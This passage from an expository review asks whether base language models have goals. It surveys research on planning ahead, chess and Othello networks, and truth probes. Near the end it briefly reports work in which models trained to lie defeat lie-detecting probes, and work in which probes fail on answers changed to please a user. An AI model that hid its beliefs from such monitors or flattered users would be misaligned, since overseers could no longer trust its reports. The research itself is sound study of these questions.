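Even without goals, a model may do more than predict tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues compare later training to the reinvention of Play-Doh as a toy, and they contrast Play-Doh with WD-40. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is one, because there is little evidence that the company ever refined the formula for that purpose. By the same standard, giving advice doesn't become a base model's function just because people ask it for advice. Further training on good advice might give it that function. On Butlin's account, though, such training would not give the model a goal if it consisted only of examples to copy.

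Grzankowski and colleagues also make an argument that applies to base models. Suppose one model is good at answering questions about baseball and another gives good baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model gives bad advice on whisking an egg. The explanation has to mention the networks of associations each model has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the claim that a model is "just" a next-token predictor to the attempt to explain evolution by genes alone, which neglected how genes work together in whole organisms.

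This is a good argument for attributing functions to structures inside a base model. If training kept some weights because they helped the network track a document's topic, then tracking the topic is their function. But something can have a function without having goals, as kidneys and hearts do. Grzankowski and colleagues also compare next-token training to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds. The comparison is too loose to support a conclusion about goals, because a base model doesn't try out responses during training.

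There may also be no fact of the matter about which systems have goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on how we first choose to describe it. You can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of doing that. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, you need a principle for deciding which goals count, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

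Butlin's condition is one such principle, and applying it requires choices, such as what counts as one output. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot once for each complete reply, and each question is unrelated to the last. If the whole reply is one output, the training is like choosing between slot machines and produces no agent. If each token is an output, every token changes the input for the next one, so the same training is an episode of interaction. The choice makes no difference for GPT-3's original training, because nothing the model produced affected the text it saw next, whether you count tokens or documents.

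The answer is less clear if you draw the boundary inside the network, around the processing of a single token.

### Preparing for later tokens

When a transformer processes a token, it can use internal states that it computed for earlier tokens, so a state computed early in a sentence may help it predict a word much later. The total loss for a document is the sum of the losses at each position, and the state at position i affects the loss at i and at every later position. Training therefore adjusts the weights that computed that state partly to lower the later losses. This means the network's internal states can be means to better predictions later in the document, although the predictions themselves can't be means to anything later in it.

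Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much networks use this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In what they call pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", preventing later losses from influencing how the networks computed earlier states.

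In an artificial task, the network read a series of random numbers and occasionally had to output a sum of sines computed from the ten previous numbers. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up when a sum is required. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this, even when only one answer in a hundred was a sum and most of the sines were never needed. Their error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for a rule that always answers zero.

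Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary text. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got nearly all of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. However, the advantage of ordinary training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

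Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in tiny networks trained on children's stories. They also examined which parts of the internal activity of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, make it possible to read off upcoming tokens. The parts that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than those that mainly affected the next one. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for much of what looks like planning ahead.

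Even when a network does pre-cache, the text it is preparing to predict is already fixed. Training can therefore reward it for getting ready to predict a rhyme, but not for steering the poem towards words that are easier to rhyme.

### Rhymes, articles and computer code

When a model generating text prepares for a later word, it is preparing for a word it will write itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can associate with a concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the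 researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" and the words leading up to it changed to fit. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so this result doesn't show that prediction alone can produce such planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, including base models. They had each model write second lines for rhyming couplets, then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the same model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, which means the earlier words in the line had been leading up to that rhyme.

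Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the base version of a small Gemma model with a version trained to follow instructions, using short programming tasks. They counted a feature as planning for a later token only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later token from the output. The instruction-trained version planned in 13 of the 24 tasks they could classify and improvised in the other 11. The base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but not always towards the right target. In this model, post-training seems to have improved planning that already existed.

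It is unclear how common such planning is. The instruction-trained Gemma completed the carrot couplet with no planning that Nainani and colleagues could detect. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models in the Qwen-3 family often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote the line so as to lead to it. Planning may also depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), small networks trained on next-token prediction mostly encoded the next few tokens in a grammar task, but encoded more distant ones in a path-finding task.

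Hanna and Ameisen's clearest example covers only two words. A model can reliably choose between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" only if it has already predicted the noun "accountant". In the largest model they examined internally, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

Butlin's answer to cases like this is that a base model might well learn to look ahead at which words could follow, but that this isn't agency if it serves only to predict the next word. In the accountant example, looking ahead might serve that purpose because people write "an" when they are about to write "accountant", so a network that works out the noun can better predict the article. Similarly, a poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses earlier words to suit it, so a network can better predict those words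 if it works out that "rabbit" is coming.

This explains well why next-token training would preserve the ability to look ahead, but it is less satisfying as a description of what happens when the model writes. The article it chooses ("a" or "an") becomes part of the text and helps produce the noun. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the target word also changed the words leading up to it. That looks like a goal if goals depend on present dispositions, though a very limited one that the prompt sets and that lasts for a single line. If goals depend on training history, a base model that did the same would have no goal, because its training never favoured anything for its effects on later inputs.

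This kind of planning doesn't favour correct answers either. One of the programming tasks required a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The base Gemma model had features for both the correct formula and an incorrect one, and it wrote the incorrect one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the incorrect formula, the model wrote the correct one.

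## Models trained on chess records: likely moves and good moves

In chess, the move a player is most likely to make may not be the best one, and researchers can measure both. Game records show how often people chose each move in a common position, and a chess engine (a program that searches far ahead) can evaluate each move. Players also have Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%.

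Chess websites store games as text that lists the moves in order, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Several researchers have trained small language models on millions of these records. The models started with random weights, and nobody gave them the rules, a board or any reward for winning. Training only raised the probability of the character that came next in the record, whether it belonged to a good move or a blunder.

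### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced the forerunner of the chess models, Othello-GPT, in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. The network was trained only on lists of moves, from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. It learned to make legal moves, and Li and colleagues trained probes that recovered the contents of each square from the network's internal activity.

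Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple linear probes did much better when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In a later re-test, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), such a probe reached an accuracy of 0.99. A baseline that doesn't work out which discs have flipped can also predict many squares correctly, but the probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

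Othello-GPT can't show whether a predictor picks good moves over likely ones, because every legal move was equally likely in its training games, whether or not it helped the player. Testing this requires records of games played by people who were trying to win.

### A network that estimates the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks had 25 million and 50 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 64% against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, rated about 1300, which implies a rating of about 1400 for the network. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training records by the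 tenth turn, so it wasn't reciting games from memory.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen erased the piece it was about to move from its internal activity, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal.

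The text did not include the players' ratings, but a probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy (69.3% with random weights). Estimating skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position.

Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. The difference between the two averages gave a "skill vector", which Karvonen added to the network's activity or subtracted from it. The table shows the larger network's score against Stockfish, in per cent. (Stockfish had less time to search than in the earlier test.)

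| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like the work of very weak players, and Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If the players are weak, the best prediction is often another bad move. Adding the skill vector more than doubled the network's score in these games, so it had been playing below its ability. In normal games the vector barely helped, so the network did not have master-level skill that it was leaving unused. Karvonen suggests this is probably because the average rating in the training games was 1690, already above the network's own level.

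### Sampling temperature and scattered errors

A network trained only on the games of weak players can play better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games in which no player was rated above a fixed limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature.

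Temperature is a setting in the code that picks tokens from the network's output. The code raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the records come equally from three players. In a certain position, each of them finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake, but each has a different favourite mistake. The best predictor averages the three players, so it gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. At temperature 1 it finds the best move 40% of the time, just as they do. At temperature 0.5 the code squares the probabilities, and the best move gets

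0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57.

As the temperature approaches zero, the network's probability of playing the best move rises to 1, although none of the players chose it every time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

Now suppose the three players all tend to make the same mistake. The network gives that mistake a probability of 0.6 and the best move 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the best move falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.31, and at temperatures near zero the network almost never plays it. The myth about broken mirrors is also a mistake that many people share.

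Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for the network to outperform the best player it learned from, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. At temperature 1, the network's average result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. In their experiments, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only about 2 percentage points, but much of that gain came from a few positions. This makes sense if a weak player plays reasonably until one blunder loses the game.

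The network with a limit of 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games weren't diverse enough, and found that players' choices in common positions varied less in that dataset. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since choices may also vary less because more players find the good move.

An earlier project, Maia, also suggests that players share some errors but not others. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each band of ratings, and each was best at predicting players near its own level. Presumably some mistakes are typical of a level, so averaging over players at that level would not remove them. Even so, the network trained on players rated around 1100 reached a Lichess rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), so averaging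 may have removed other mistakes.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each got 20% of the facts right and erred independently. A model trained on what these experts wrote got over 80% right at temperature zero. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so assuming independent errors is generous. The vote also can't find a move that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues describe their own result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

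### How coherent is the network's picture of the game?

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks have a "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines this as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data, which in a board game is the position. The probes are good evidence for a world model in this sense, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board representations in seven language models. It is less clear that the networks have learned the rules in a form that still works in unfamiliar games.

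Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks, some of them on Karvonen's Lichess games. None of the networks always followed the rules, though those trained on large datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. They also wrote an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on the Lichess games by next-token prediction alone, this opponent drew an illegal move in just under 40% of games, and in 86% when the games opened with 60 random moves.

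One reason may be that forbidden moves and terrible moves are both absent from a record of good play, so the record gives no way to tell them apart. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding about an Othello network trained on championship games. When researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced were invalid.

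Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board position their probes read from a network had little influence on its moves. When they chose moves to make the probe misread the board, about four-fifths of the Lichess network's illegal moves were illegal even on the board the probe recovered. This seems to contradict Karvonen, whose edits to the network's internal board changed its moves. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller network, 85.5% of moves were legal with layer 5 edited and 42.5% with layer 8, the last, which was hardly better than the 41% with no edit. Both results could be right if the network uses the board in its middle layers and has mostly chosen its move by the last one.

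In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks use such a representation when they learn a new task. They took a network that predicted Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

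They found something similar with planets. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces and fitted formulas to its answers, they got a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. These tests suggest that a network may not rely on such representations when the task changes.

However, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a larger chess network, with 270 million parameters, consistently chose valid moves in positions very unlike its training data. Next-token training rewards a network for learning as much of the game as it needs to predict the records, and that amount seems to depend on the records and the network.

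### Does the model play to win?

Davis and Sukthankar (2024) say that a similar chess network "does not play to win" because its training only minimised prediction loss. That reason isn't enough by itself, since the loss doesn't determine how a network works inside. Karvonen's random openings provide better evidence. A player who wants to win has no reason to play worse because the earlier moves were bad, but Karvonen's network did. Using the skill vector to indicate that the players were strong restored much of the lost performance. It didn't restore all of it, so unfamiliar positions may explain some of the decline.

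*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies the same pattern in Maia-2, which predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings. Maia-2 is not a text model, and its users supply the skill level that Karvonen's network had to infer. To find out whether a low rating removed knowledge from the network or changed how the network used it, Jiao and colleagues selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones.

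The researchers trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only activity from the highest rating, the share was still 80%. This suggests that even at low ratings, the network's activity contained the information needed to find most of the best moves.

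These results don't show that the weak player contains a complete strong one. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. It is also less surprising that facts about the board remain readable in a network that receives the board as input. But both experiments fit the view that these networks use their knowledge of chess to match a player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a successor, Maia-3, that represents the player's strength as a point on a line between a "weak" vector and a "strong" one. A rating of 1000 is 80% weak and 20% strong.

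A low temperature doesn't give a network the aim of winning either, since it favours the most common move, even when that move is a mistake many players make. Setting the skill level high does produce moves that tend to win, because strong players choose them. On Butlin's account this is still imitation, as it is for the network trained to copy the Atari player.

Developers can also make the likely move a good one by changing the training records. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network, on 13.4 million chess positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT-Base, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of chess games and writing. KinGPT was still trained to predict the next token, and its preference for good moves came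 from the choice of data. Tang attributes such scores largely to pattern-matching. A version trained only on positions from Stockfish's games against itself found 2.2% of the moves, though it had less than 1/200 as many positions to learn from.

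## Small models trained on mixed true and false statements: when prediction favours truth

Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' skill because skill helps to predict moves. A text predictor might similarly benefit from working out whether a document is accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare such a predictor to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, since accurate beliefs make her money. A network that only predicts tokens might likewise keep track of what is true, if that improves its predictions. Small networks are good for studying this because researchers can decide exactly which statements in the training text are true.

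### Why falsehoods might cluster

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that in ordinary text true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A predictor that classifies the first claim as false can therefore assign a higher probability to the second.

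The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. Among the mentions with a definite label, 2.1% were of events that had not happened. If these were scattered at random, about 0.044% of pairs of mentions from the same article would contain two of them. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that.

This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Such labels record what an article reports, so an accurate statement that a strike did not happen counts as a "false" mention. The clustering could arise partly because some articles are about plans that were not carried out.

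### One hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a training set in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. They might stand for "capital of France", "Paris", "nationality of Churchill" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, the program that generates the data gives both subjects their correct attributes; otherwise it picks both attributes at random. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore indicates whether the second is likely to be correct.

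Suppose a predictor has memorised every correct attribute, and there are a great many possible attributes. If it ignores the first pair, it does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest over the alternatives. If it uses the first pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. This saves log₂(1/ρ) bits on each true example and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on each false one, so the average saving is

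H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.8, the saving is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits. It peaks at 1 bit when half the examples are true (ρ = 0.5) and falls to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. To achieve this saving, the predictor needs to store only one bit, which records whether the first pair was true.

Even 0.08 bits, with ρ at 0.99, was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and then gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 in every example, even when the first attribute was wrong. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones using the network's internal activity. At roughly the same time, the network began to assign the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was wrong.

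Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the network. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute given in the text. If the two attributes match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. A standard operation called normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction for the second subject. The network therefore predicts the second attribute more sharply after a true first pair.

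"True" here only means that an attribute usually appears with its subject. If most texts about broken mirrors linked them to bad luck, the same mechanism would presumably treat the myth as true and the accurate statement as false. The network learned the distinction even when only one in a thousand training examples was false, but not when all of them were true.

### What larger models do after a false sentence

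Real text is much messier, so Ravfogel and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the share of test facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the score of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The two phases overlapped much more than in the small network, and normalisation did not seem to produce the distinction. The small network therefore shows one way a predictor can come to separate true from false, but larger models may do it differently.

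The hypothesis also predicts that a model will be less likely to state a fact after reading falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers then computed the difference between the model's average activity on true sentences and on false ones, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. The model therefore evidently uses something along the direction of this difference when it chooses its words. But such a signal is just as useful for predicting more false statements after false ones as for predicting more true statements after true ones.

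### Do truth directions track truth?

Ravfogel and colleagues were trying to explain an earlier finding. Several groups had reported truth directions, which are directions in a network's internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for one without telling their probe which statements were true. They paired each yes-no question with the answer "Yes" and then with "No", recorded a model's activity on both versions, and trained a probe to give the versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. The probe's loss was

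(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the loss is zero only if the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it did not fall. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements along a line.

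Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements using LLaMA 30B, an earlier Meta model. The probes classified 81% to 83% of a set of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. The method of Burns and colleagues was 50% to 57% accurate on simple statements and their negations, mostly because the probe had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

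They also raised an objection that better probes would not remove. A probe might detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", or whether it appears in textbooks, rather than truth itself. These properties coincide with truth on a list of uncontroversial statements. Logical consistency doesn't separate them either, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. This is a serious worry about a text predictor, since its training rewards it for knowing what people commonly write. Researchers can test a probe on known misconceptions like the mirror myth, but not on misconceptions they share.

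Probes' errors on negated sentences depend partly on which layer researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." The probes in layers 4 to 10 of 32 got almost every negated sentence wrong, but those in the middle layers classified them correctly.

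Probes had trouble with harder statements, and changing the layer did not fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on one-step sums also did badly on longer ones. Even asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, changed the direction the probes found.

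Results from other tests differ on how far truth directions generalise. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the directions for different tasks are mostly at nearly right angles to each other, and a probe trained on one task works on another only if the two tasks' directions are aligned. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

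Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both can be right because general and specialised directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. One of the five was fictional truth, such as the fact that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. The probes' success on fictional truth counts slightly against the idea that they track how the world is, and fits the suggestion that they track what is written in the relevant texts.

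The same probes nearly failed, scoring about 0.55, on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of case together did well on all of them, so a general direction did exist, but the model may not use it. In a smaller Llama model, adjusting activity along the general direction slightly reduced the preference for correct answers, whereas adjusting it along most of the specialised directions slightly increased that preference.

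Post-training also affects how well probes for other kinds of truth work on answers changed to please a user. In the 70-billion-parameter model, these probes scored 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

A harder test for lie detectors is to train models to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney (2026) trained 13 models this way in *Did you lie?* and checked their beliefs by reading their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on the trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

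Together, these experiments show fairly clearly that a language model's activity differs between ordinary facts and ordinary falsehoods. They are much weaker evidence that the model has a single representation of truth, separate from what texts generally present as true.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

A network's outputs may give a falsehood as much probability as the truth, whatever the network represents internally. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using 5,000 maths problems. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

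In one version of the text, the errors were unrelated to one another. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next would contain a different kind of mistake. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

Krestnikov measured how much probability each network gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced:

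share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors).

Correct and wrong solutions were equally common, so a network that copied these frequencies would score 50%. The table gives the scores in per cent, along with results from the more common test, which measures how often a network prefers the correct solution to a single wrong one.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: share | Scattered errors: usual test | One false rule: share |
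|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

The largest of these networks favoured the truth over scattered errors but not over a consistent false rule. The shares against the false rule are a little under 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest network's share was 49.3%. Small networks also put probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers their shares against scattered errors, so those low shares do not mean that the small networks favoured falsehood.

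The loss does not reward this preference, since moving from 50% to 59% slightly raises the average loss, by about 0.02 bits per problem. The preference must therefore come from how the network learns and generalises. A plausible reason is that the correct method applies to every problem, while no comparable rule connects the scattered errors.

Even when errors outnumbered correct solutions, the networks favoured correct solutions more than their frequency in the training data would predict, provided the errors followed no common rule. With four such errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter network assigned the correct solution a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. When the errors all followed one false rule, the networks favoured whichever solution was more common. In a similar set of problems, the smallest network favoured the false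 solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

### Why the usual test exaggerates

Suppose half the training answers to a problem are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A network that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. It therefore rates the correct answer above any single wrong one without favouring truth. The same effect helped Zhang and colleagues' chess networks at low temperature, because the players' mistakes were spread over different moves.

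The effect also helps when a network writes out its own solutions and always takes the most likely next token. The 86-million-parameter network solved 53% of test problems after training on scattered errors and 36% after training on consistent ones. Some of that gap could arise because scattered errors divide the probability among different wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence of a preference than the 59% share.

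Krestnikov relied on the usual test in the first version of the paper and has since withdrawn several of its claims. Its main idea was that training compresses the corpus and favours truth over scattered errors because the errors take more information to store. Krestnikov tested this by replacing one false rule with two and choosing between them at random for each problem. The smallest network's preference for the truth seemed to rise from 47% to 79% of pairs, but the share of probability it gave to the truth hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

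Another experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table takes more information to store, so the network should have favoured true answers more often as the table grew. In the 86-million-parameter network, the share of cases where it did so fell from 55.6% with one entry in the table to 51.3% with 64.

The table with one entry is also an exception to the main result. It amounts to one consistent false rule, but the network still favoured the truth, so it is too strong to say that networks never favour the truth over a consistent error. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this result differs.

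Whether the network can predict the error from the problem seems to matter more. In a further experiment, a digit in each problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, and the network could learn the connection. In networks of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the truth's share was then 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. The truth still had roughly twice the probability of the particular wrong answer that the corpus used, so the lower share doesn't show that the networks had come to favour the false answers. They may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

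Krestnikov also trained networks on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names swapped according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The networks preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one false version, so the result could not be affected by probability being split among several false versions. A popular misconception resembles these swapped names more than it resembles scattered algebra errors, because many documents repeat the same false claim.

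## Base models answering factual questions: repeated misconceptions and invented facts

Krestnikov planted the errors in his training text, so he knew which falsehoods his networks had seen. Ordinary text contains many falsehoods that nobody planted, and it leaves out most facts. A base model that predicts such text well will make false statements in two ways, by repeating mistakes that many people make and by making up details it has no way of predicting.

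### Questions that people get wrong

Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to measure what they call imitative falsehoods, which are mistakes that models repeat from human writing. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which people often write. A better predictor might give that answer more reliably. By contrast, GPT-3 answered that 1241 × 123 is 14812 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor would make fewer such errors.

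The test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. Models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers judged the answers by a strict standard, counting a claim as false if it is true only within a tradition, such as that Libras have friendly personalities.

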